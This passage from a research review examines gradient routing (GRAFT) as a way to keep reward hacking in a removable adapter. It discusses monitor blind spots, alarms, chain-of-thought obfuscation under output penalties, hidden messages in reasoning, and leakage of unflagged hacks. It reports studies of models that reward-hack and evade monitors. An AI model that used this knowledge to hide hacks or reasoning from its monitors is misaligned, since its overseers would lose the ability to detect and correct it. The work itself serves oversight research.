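Switching off the forget adapter reduced hacking without making the model worse at programming. The average share of hidden tests passed on LeetCode-Hackable rose from 27.2% to 31.3%, and the share of problems solved on HumanEval rose from 67.0% to 68.9%.

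The model trained with a reward penalty hacked about as often on LeetCode-Hackable as the complete GRAFT policy. Penalising one way of cheating on the puzzles did not stop the model from cheating elsewhere, and the model had no separate part that the developers could switch off for comparison. The control without routing had such a part, but it still hacked about twice as often as the starting model after that part was removed.

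The amount of transfer varied widely between training runs. Across eight runs, the standard deviation of the complete policy's hack rate was 15 points on LeetCode-Hackable. On HumanEval it was 7.7 points, almost as large as the average, so a developer with a single model might have seen very little extra hacking there.

The transfer also depended heavily on the prompt format. Ward and colleagues tried five less familiar versions, and the transfer persisted only in the one that let the model see the LeetCode tests but not edit them. In that version, the complete policy hacked in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, its hack rate stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's.

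An inspector who tried only one of these five versions, picked at random, would have had an 80% chance of finding almost nothing. Finding almost nothing in a forget adapter is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned no general tendency to hack. The model may have the tendency but show it only when given a cue that the inspector's prompts lack, such as a test file in a familiar layout.

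Removing the adapter in those four versions still lowered the model's performance on the programming problems by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter was contributing to ordinary work while adding hardly any hacks. This is expected because the forget adapter also learns from every unflagged answer, including the honest ones. Inspectors who run it will see a mixture of unwanted behaviour and useful skill, and its name is a poor guide to how much of each it contains.

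### Activity as an alarm

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues suggested that developers could leave an isolated module in place and watch it. If the module holds a known capability, strong activity in it would show that the model is using that capability. Overseers could then step in, or allow only certain people to use the capability. The problems they have in mind, described in an appendix, include a factory-planning system that manipulates market prices to meet its targets and a research assistant that uses its knowledge of psychology to win good evaluations instead of being accurate.

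GRAFT has no gate like the one in the gridworld, which showed how far each expert controlled the agent, so developers would have to choose what to measure. They could measure the size of the forget adapter's output, g_F(x), at each position in the text. This costs almost nothing, but a large output need not have much effect on the words the model writes. A more direct measure would compare the probability of an answer with and without the adapter:

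score = log π_both(answer) − log π_retain(answer)

Suppose the model writes "actually" in its reply about the banana. If that word had a probability of 90% with both adapters on and 1% with only the retain adapter, it would add log(0.90 / 0.01), or about 4.5, to the score. A word with the same probability in both configurations would add nothing. Computing this would take a second forward pass, but the program could process all the words at once because the reply would already be written.

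The score would also work in the deployment configuration, with the forget adapter off. The model would write its answer, and the program would compute how much more probable that answer would be with the adapter on. A high score might reveal a hack that had leaked into the retain adapter, if the forget adapter had learned the same kind of hack.

One obstacle is that the adapter also does some ordinary work, which would raise the scores of some honest answers and could set off false alarms. Even a fairly low rate of false alarms matters when hacks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are hacks, an alarm that goes off for 90% of the hacks and 5% of the honest answers will produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

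The alarm would also miss any hack that the forget adapter never learned, because that hack would not raise the score. Developers would have to keep the alarm out of the reward. If they penalised answers with high scores, training would favour hacks that rely on the retain adapter, which would undo the separation that makes the alarm possible.

There is no known test of such an alarm on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues showed their gridworld policy's gate values on one board where neither square had oversight, but did not measure how often the gate would have given a correct warning. Roland and colleagues did not test an alarm either, but their evidence is somewhat more relevant. When they switched off a knowledge module, most of the increase in loss fell on a few tokens specific to that module's subject. An alarm needs this kind of selectivity, but a rewritten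 test can use the same words as an honest one, unlike text about virology, which has its own vocabulary.

Countdown-Code would be convenient for a first test because a program can count every hack in it. Researchers could compute the score for each answer and see how well it separates honest solutions from each type of hack, including those the monitor misses. They would also need to compare the score with a simple probe trained on the same flags, because the alarm would add little if the probe did as well.

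### Access control through removable modules

Roland and colleagues tested a more basic form of control, in which the developer decides before a conversation begins which modules the model may use. They did so because some knowledge has both good and bad uses. A vaccine researcher may need a model that knows virology, but most other customers do not. Under *least privilege*, a long-standing principle in computer security, each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires.

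Developers could get the same effect by training a separate model for each group of customers and leaving out the data that group should not have. For the five versions in the main test on real data (general knowledge alone, or with one of four special subjects), this took five times as much computation as a single training run, which is all the modular model needed. Four modules that developers can turn on or off independently give 16 combinations, and the computation needed for training does not rise with the number of combinations they offer.

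To compare methods, the researchers converted each loss into a *compute ratio*. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and measured what fraction of its training it needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ideal ratio is 1 or more for subjects a customer may use and 0 for the rest.

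No method came near 0. In a smaller test on children's stories, with the alien-encounters module on and the deadlines module off, the modular model had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A separate model trained without any stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. Much of what a model needs to predict a specialised text is general knowledge of language, which the core keeps. Switching off a module therefore approximates ignorance of the subject about as well as leaving out the data does.

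The modules also worked in combination. With all four switched on, the model predicted virology text about as well as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. For comparison, the researchers took a model that had learned only general text and added a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Those adapters worked well one at a time, but switching on all four made the model worse at every kind of text. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference.

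In another experiment, only half of the training data had labels. When a batch had no label, the researchers switched on the core and every module and trained them all on it. With filtering or LoRA adapters, they had to treat such a batch as general text. The modular model's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say this explanation needs direct investigation.

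They also tried retraining the model on the missing subjects, using about half a million tokens of text for each. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more text or computing power could partly teach a subject even to a model that had never been trained on it.

These results concern knowledge that a model acquires in its initial training on text, measured by how well the model predicts text. The researchers say that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, could either reinforce or erode the separation, and they do not know which. The switches depend on who the customer is, not on what the model is doing, so they would not reveal that a model was misusing an authorised module.

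Unlike knowledge of virology, a tendency to hack is something few customers would want. A company that wants help finding weaknesses in its own tests might be an exception, and it could be allowed to use a version with the forget adapter on. Nobody is known to have tried this.

### Separating the reasoner from the writer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of hacking. But if they lower the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a hack, the model may learn to hack without mentioning it, much as a model penalised for writing "actually" can switch to "indeed". One response is to base the reward only on the answer.

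It is easy to expose the chain of thought to a grader by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an OpenAI report that the language models scoring answers in some of its recent training runs also had access to the chain of thought. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake.

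Even a monitor that never sees the reasoning can affect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens, one of which is through shared parameters. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes admitting a hack less likely in the answer may also make it less likely in the reasoning.

The other is through the reward. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of the reasoning multiplied by the probability of the answer given that reasoning, so the policy-gradient step has two terms:

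θ ← θ + α · A · [∇ log π(reasoning) + ∇ log π(answer | reasoning)]

The advantage A multiplies both terms. A penalty on the answer lowers A, which also makes the reasoning before the answer less likely.

For example, suppose a policy always passes its test by hacking, for which it gets a reward of 1, but it gets a penalty of 1 if its answer admits the hack. In half of its responses, the reasoning discusses the hack openly, and the answer admits it 50% of the time. In the other half, the reasoning doesn't mention the hack, and the answer admits it only 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.5 when the reasoning mentions the hack and 0.9 when it doesn't. The overall mean is 0.7, so the average advantages are −0.2 and +0.2, and training makes the reasoning less open even though no monitor has read it.

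*Reward targeting* deals with this second effect by giving the two terms different advantages:

θ ← θ + α · [A_task · ∇ log π(reasoning) + A_total · ∇ log π(answer | reasoning)]

A_task leaves out the penalty and A_total includes it. In the example, every episode earns the same task reward, so A_task is always zero and the penalty no longer favours silent reasoning. The model still learns to avoid the penalty in its answers. But both terms update the same parameters, so concealment learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning.

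Using two models prevents that spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed such a split in 2024 under the name "Shoggoth and Face". The "Shoggoth" writes the reasoning, and the "Face" reads it and writes the answer. Pressure to look good then falls on the Face. The proposal also includes a third model that rewords the reasoning before the Face reads it, to make it harder for the Shoggoth to pass hidden messages through its word choice.

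A full separation needs both remedies, with two models and a different reward for each. The reasoner should learn from the task reward alone and the writer from the total. If both learned from the total, the reasoner in the example would still have an advantage of −0.2 for open reasoning and +0.2 for silent reasoning, because the writer's penalty would count against the reasoner. Drori and colleagues reported that their remedies gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training did.

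The split has drawbacks even when it works. Developers have to train and run a second model, or at least a second set of parameters. The penalty isn't used to train the reasoner, so the reasoner can't learn to plan answers that avoid it. The writer can fix rude wording on its own, but if the penalty is for an action in the reasoner's plan, such as deleting a file, the writer has to depart from that plan, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the system will do.

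Like gradient routing, this arrangement controls which parameters learn from which signal. It divides each episode by position, with the reasoning training one model and the answer training the other, so it needs no monitor to decide where an update goes. But it does not remove misbehaviour. If hacking earns the task reward, the reasoner will learn to hack, though its plans are more likely to remain readable.

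GRAFT gives the forget adapter similar but narrower protection. It keeps the monitor's flags out of the reward, but any other penalty still reaches the adapter. If a second model marked down answers that looked dishonest, the forget adapter would learn from those scores too, and its output might then reveal less to an inspector. Developers could use reward targeting within GRAFT so that such a penalty applied only to the answer, not to the reasoning.

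Readable evidence of misbehaviour helps only if someone acts on it. In an online comment, the AI researcher Abram Demski (abramdemski) doubted that developers should be encouraged to leave the chain of thought out of safety training, because large companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results. He held this view with very low confidence, and later linked to his updated thinking, which followed a discussion with Kokotajlo.

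## When does the separation fail?

In most of the GRAFT experiments, removing the forget adapter stopped nearly all of the hacking. In one experiment, the model still hacked more than half the time after the removal, and in others it lost part of the skill the designers wanted. These failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### A monitor that misses the commonest hack

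The worst known result comes from the addition task. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor caught and which it missed, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time.

The four rewarded words are close to synonyms and were the same in both versions, so differences between the hacks are unlikely to explain the failure. But the swapped monitor missed "indeed", the word the policy was already most likely to use.

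The separation mostly held after the same swap in two other tasks, one about cities and one about flattery. In those tasks, the swapped monitor would have caught about 41% and 67% of the untrained model's hacks, respectively, compared with 19% in the addition task. The separation can still hold when this share is low, as it did in object_qa.

According to Ward and colleagues, this kind of failure occurs when what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks does not carry over to unflagged ones. They give the 60% figure in a single sentence and do not say how much it varied between runs. The figure shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it would be with other monitors.

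Developers could check for unknown hacks that survive in the deployed model by hiding one known kind of hack from the monitor during training. If the deployed model still used that hack, they would have good reason to think that unknown hacks had survived too. If it didn't, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an unknown hack may have less in common with the flagged hacks than the hidden one does.

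### Lower recall

In the six small tasks, the monitor normally flags every hack outside its blind spot. Ward and colleagues also tried weaker monitors, which flagged each of these detectable hacks with a probability of 50%, 25% or 10%. The weaker monitors still missed every hack in the blind spot, so their recall over all hacks was lower than these percentages. In object_qa, a monitor that flags 10% of the detectable hacks flags about 2% of all the hacks in the untrained model's answers.

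GRAFT left less hacking than a reward penalty did at every level of recall, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10% recall. However, it often performed worse than the penalty on the intended task.

The comparison puts the penalty at a slight disadvantage because the researchers fixed it at 2 for all these runs. If the monitor flags a hack one time in ten, a penalty of 2 lowers the policy's reward by only 0.2 on average, while flattering words can raise it by up to 0.9. The penalty then no longer deters even the hacks the monitor can detect. In the main experiment, the researchers chose between penalties of 2, 5 and 10 for each task, and a penalty of 10 would have lowered the reward by 1.0 on average. But no penalty, however large, can deter hacks in the monitor's blind spot.

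The weaker monitor probably affected GRAFT's anchor updates too, since in these tasks they use the same flags and the same penalty of 2. At 10% recall, an anchor answer that gained 0.9 reward from flattery would still keep 0.7 of it on average after the penalty, and the retain adapter would learn from that answer. This could be one reason GRAFT did well often but not always.

Developers can usually catch more hacks by flagging more doubtful answers, but then they also flag more honest ones. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. A hack monitor with those figures would send 56 honest answers to the forget adapter for every 44 hacks, and developers would delete what the policy had learned from those honest answers when they removed the adapter.

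### Useful skill in the removed part

Unflagged honest answers update both adapters, so discarding the removable one also deletes part of what the policy learned from those answers, even if the monitor never raises a false alarm.

On the number puzzles, the loss seems to have been small. The control without routing also lost one of its two adapters but still solved about as many puzzles as the GRAFT model. GRAFT without anchor updates did nearly as well, so practice in the deployment configuration doesn't explain this. A likelier reason is that the share of puzzles solved isn't proportional to the adapters' contribution. A model solves a puzzle once the right expression is probable enough, and half of what it learned may be enough for that.

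The separation may be more likely to fail on harder tasks. Anchor updates help only if the anchor task requires the same skill as the target task, and the designers have to know that the policy can't hack the anchor task. Ward and colleagues suggest looking for easier versions of the target task that people can verify, but these would leave out whatever the policy can learn only from the hard cases.

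### When hacking crowds out the task

Removing the part can't recover a skill that the policy never learned. The sorting task shows how a flawed reward can prevent learning. The model sorts a list of digits and is rewarded for the share of positions it gets right. On half the prompts, it also gets a bonus for copying the list in its original order. The bonus is the share of positions that match the original list, minus the share that would match if the answer were sorted correctly.

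For example, the list 2 8 5 1 9 becomes 1 2 5 8 9 when sorted, which matches the original in two of the five positions. Copying the original therefore scores 0.4 for sorting plus a bonus of 0.6, for a total of 1.0. A perfectly sorted list also scores 1.0, but copying takes no skill. A list with two digits in the wrong places scores at most 0.8, including any bonus.

In the usual version of the task, the prompts without a bonus carry an instruction about the output format. The model can learn to copy when the instruction is missing and to sort when it is there. Ward and colleagues also tried a harder version without the instruction. The only remaining cue was that lists without a bonus began with their largest number. The model didn't learn to use this cue and copied every list, so it never learned to sort.

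GRAFT could not help, because it left the reward for copying in place. Once the policy only copies, all of its answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and there is no sorted list to reinforce. The policy trained with a reward penalty sorted slightly better. The penalty removed the incentive to copy where the monitor could recognise it, which left more prompts on which learning to sort could increase the reward.

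Something similar can happen in a larger model. When Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles without intervention, two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below the starting model's. GRAFT avoided this, but routing may not be the reason, because the control without routing avoided it too, and both used a third of the learning rate of the runs that collapsed.

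One remedy is to combine penalties with routing. Developers with several monitors could penalise what some of them flag and route what the others flag. The penalty would suit a check that is hard to evade, such as comparing the returned files with the originals. With only one monitor, developers can penalise flagged anchors and route flagged target answers, as in the small tasks. This puts some pressure on the retain adapter to evade the monitor, which GRAFT is meant to avoid.

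### A remaining part that can't work alone

Leaving out the anchor updates ruined the deployed model's performance in two of the six small tasks but did not significantly harm it on the number puzzles.

The two-parameter model suggests how the damage could arise. Ordinary updates depend on the combined output of the two parts, so they don't constrain what the kept part produces alone. Suppose the kept part a and the removable part b are both 0.5, and the output is their sum. In each round, flagged hacks raise the output by 0.2 by changing b alone, and honest answers lower it by 0.2 by changing both parts equally. After one round, the output is 1 again, but a has fallen to 0.4 and b has risen to 0.6. After 20 rounds, a is −1.5 and b is 2.5. The model still behaves as it did at the start when both parts are on, but with b off its output is −1.5, a value that never occurred in training. An anchor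 update uses a alone, so it would pull a back up.

This drift takes time, which fits the results, since the small tasks ran for 500 to 2,000 steps and the number puzzles for only 200. But Qwen3-8B could already solve 60% of the puzzles with both adapters off, so it also depended less on what the retain adapter learned. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Removal can also damage models trained only on text. When Cloud and colleagues removed the virology neurons from their 0.7-billion-parameter model, its loss rose by 1.7 on virology text and by 1.9 on ordinary text. They then trained it for 32 steps on ordinary text (about 4 million tokens) and briefly on two virology passages. This undid most of the damage on both kinds of text, though less completely on virology. Ordinary text is fairly safe to retrain on because little of it is about virology. After reinforcement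 learning with a flawed reward, the obvious repair would be more training on the task, which is riskier because that task taught the policy to hack.

### Capabilities and dispositions

Cloud and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2024 by distinguishing two things one might try to isolate, capabilities and dispositions. A *capability* is the processing a network needs to behave in a certain way, and a *disposition* is the processing that determines whether it does. For an agent that walks to a red tile, recognising the tile and working out the shortest path are capabilities. A component that receives the paths to a red tile and a blue tile and gives high probability to moves towards the red one is a disposition. The researchers stress that these definitions are informal.

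Capabilities are hard to separate because good and bad behaviour often need the same ones. Someone who defends computer systems has to know much of what an attacker knows, so removing the attacker's skills would also remove skills the defender needs. If developers can separate a capability, the rest is fairly simple. They can freeze the remaining network and train a new output stage on top of it. This training can't recover information that the network no longer contains, just as a newly trained decoder could not rebuild the lower digits in the digit autoencoder.

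Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to separate, since the wanted and unwanted behaviour can still share capabilities. However, during training, one part of a network may determine the policy's behaviour in some situations and another part in the rest. After the designers remove one part, the other has to handle every situation, including those where it previously had little or no influence. Nothing in its training guarantees that it will handle them well.

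In the gridworld, the researchers tested the Diamond expert this way on boards where the gate had favoured the Ghost expert. It mostly worked, perhaps because the 5 × 5 boards are so similar. They note that a policy may not behave coherently after losing an active part, so this approach to oversight may need new ideas.

### Training after removal

Reward hacking is mostly a disposition to use abilities the model already has. A model that can program is able to write a test that accepts anything, and it keeps that ability after the designers remove the forget adapter. Further training with the same flawed reward can bring the disposition back.

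On the number puzzles, the deployed model hacked in 1.6% of its answers. A round of 1,024 answers would therefore contain about 16 hacks. The original training started with about 48, and ordinary training from there produced a policy that hacked most of the time. If the deployed model were trained further, hacking might spread more slowly, because the model solves 79% of the puzzles honestly and a hack earns nothing extra on those. On the other 21%, a hack would still earn more than a failed attempt.

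Cloud and colleagues see two ways around this. Developers can remove the disposition and train no further, or train further only on cases with reliable labels. Anchor updates are a third way, since they give the remaining part its practice before the removal. Developers who need another round of reinforcement learning could also switch the forget adapter back on and resume routing, but they would have to keep the adapter and have a monitor suited to the new tasks.

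No one is known to have trained a GRAFT model further after removal. The encouraging results on retraining concern knowledge of a subject, such as the sevenfold increase in the training needed to relearn biology that Shilov and colleagues measured. A model that has lost only a tendency to hack may need far fewer examples than one that has to relearn many facts, because it still has everything else the hack requires.

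### What the kept part already knew

Routing controls what a part learns during training but does not erase what it learned before. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) measures how much this matters when developers start from a finished model. The experiment used a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The researchers added new experts, tried to move the model's knowledge of hazardous biology into them, and then tested what remained in the original experts.

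With gradient masking alone, using Shilov and colleagues' rule, the original experts still scored 68.4% on the biology measure. Masking stopped them from learning more biology but did not remove what they had already learned. The researchers therefore added two mechanisms, one that keeps general text out of the new experts and one that trains the router to treat the two kinds of text differently. Adding only one of these barely changed the score (65.9% or 70.2%, depending on which was added), while adding both gave the lowest score.

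GRAFT also starts from a finished model and freezes its parameters. On the LeetCode-Hackable problems, removing the forget adapter returned Qwen3-8B's hack rate to roughly the starting model's level, which was above zero. This is about what one would expect, since the method keeps out new learning but doesn't remove tendencies the original model already has. To remove those, developers would need to do something more, such as filter the earlier training data.

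### Leakage under continued training

Each hack that the monitor misses still updates both adapters if it earns an above-average reward. Longer training produces more of these hacks, even though GRAFT gives the policy no direct incentive to evade the monitor.

For a rough calculation, suppose the policy produces 100 hacks, each with one unit of learning, and the retain adapter receives half of what the policy learns from every unflagged one. If the monitor has a recall of R over all hacks, the retain adapter receives

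100 · (1 − R) · ½

units. That is 5 units at 90% recall and 45 at 10%. With no monitor at all it would be 50, so a monitor that catches one hack in ten hardly helps by itself. The calculation ignores absorption, as well as the other effects that may reduce what the retain adapter learns. If leakage were about 1%, as in the Spanish-story experiment, the 90 unflagged hacks would contribute 0.9 units instead of 45. Whether GRAFT's low hack rates at low recall will last therefore depends heavily on mechanisms that researchers have barely measured in reinforcement learning.

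Recall can also fall during training without any incentive to evade the monitor. Suppose a flagged hack and an unflagged one earn the same reward. If the policy samples the unflagged hack more often in one batch, that hack gets more reinforcement and becomes more common in the next. Over many batches, the policy may settle on one of them largely by chance. It will settle on the unflagged hack more reliably if that hack is easier, or earns slightly more for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

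Leakage can reinforce itself if the model can hack the anchor task. Once the retain adapter has learned an unflagged hack, the hack starts to appear in the anchor answers. The forget adapter is off for those answers, so all of the learning from the hack goes into the retain adapter. Using anchor tasks where hacking earns no reward would prevent this.

Developers add selection pressure if they train many models with GRAFT and keep the one with the highest reward and the fewest flags. This favours models in which unflagged hacks have leaked into the retain adapter, even though the monitor never affected the reward during training.

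*Weight decay*, which shrinks every trained parameter slightly at each step, may also slowly undo the separation. Ward and colleagues used it for Qwen3-8B. In the two-parameter model, weight decay shrinks the difference between a and b. Unflagged cases change both equally, so if flagged hacks became rare late in training, nothing would restore the difference. At the highest learning rate in the puzzle experiment, decay alone would take about 41,000 steps to halve the difference, so the effect is far too small to notice in a run of 200 steps.

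Some of the evidence on longer training is more encouraging. In some of the small tasks, hacking in the deployment configuration fell late in training, after the reward had levelled off. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and gave the larger ones more text. On the removed subjects, the larger models fell further behind a model trained on all the data than the smaller ones did, and they stayed close to models that had never seen those subjects. However, this training used complete labels and a fixed collection of text, so the models could not produce more of whatever the labels missed.

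### Limits of the tests

The longest GRAFT runs, on the addition and cities tasks, covered 2,000 steps of 512 target answers each, or about a million answers. These runs used a model with 135 million parameters, and its hacks were single words. The number-puzzle run used a more capable model and had more realistic hacks, but it was short and produced few undetectable hacks.

In all the reinforcement-learning experiments, an episode was a single reply, so the experiments did not test how much of a longer episode to route. An agent may take 60 honest steps towards fixing a program and then tamper with the test in its final step. If the monitor flags the whole episode, only the forget adapter learns from the honest steps, and that learning is lost when the designers delete the adapter. Routing only the tampering step would avoid this loss, but the monitor would have to identify that step. The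 Terminal Wrench experiment did involve many turns, but its labels covered whole records and the model learned by imitation.

The monitors were simple rules, and the researchers designed their blind spots. Ward and colleagues did not test a language model as the judge, although they consider one a plausible choice for real training and expect that it may interact differently with routing. What a judge will miss is less clear-cut than what a word list will miss, so a judge may miss a hack in one answer and catch almost the same hack in the next. That could help GRAFT, because the forget adapter would then learn from examples close to the ones the judge missed. But a judge may also consistently miss hacks that come with a convincing explanation and flag honest answers that look odd.

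Ward and colleagues chose settings in which a penalty fails, so their results also don't show how often developers would need GRAFT. Where a penalty works, it can teach the policy to avoid hacking, and developers have no part to remove. Developers who used GRAFT there would often lose task performance to protect against a problem they don't have. But they can't easily tell which situation they are in, because a policy that has stopped hacking and one that hacks only in the blind spot raise equally few flags.
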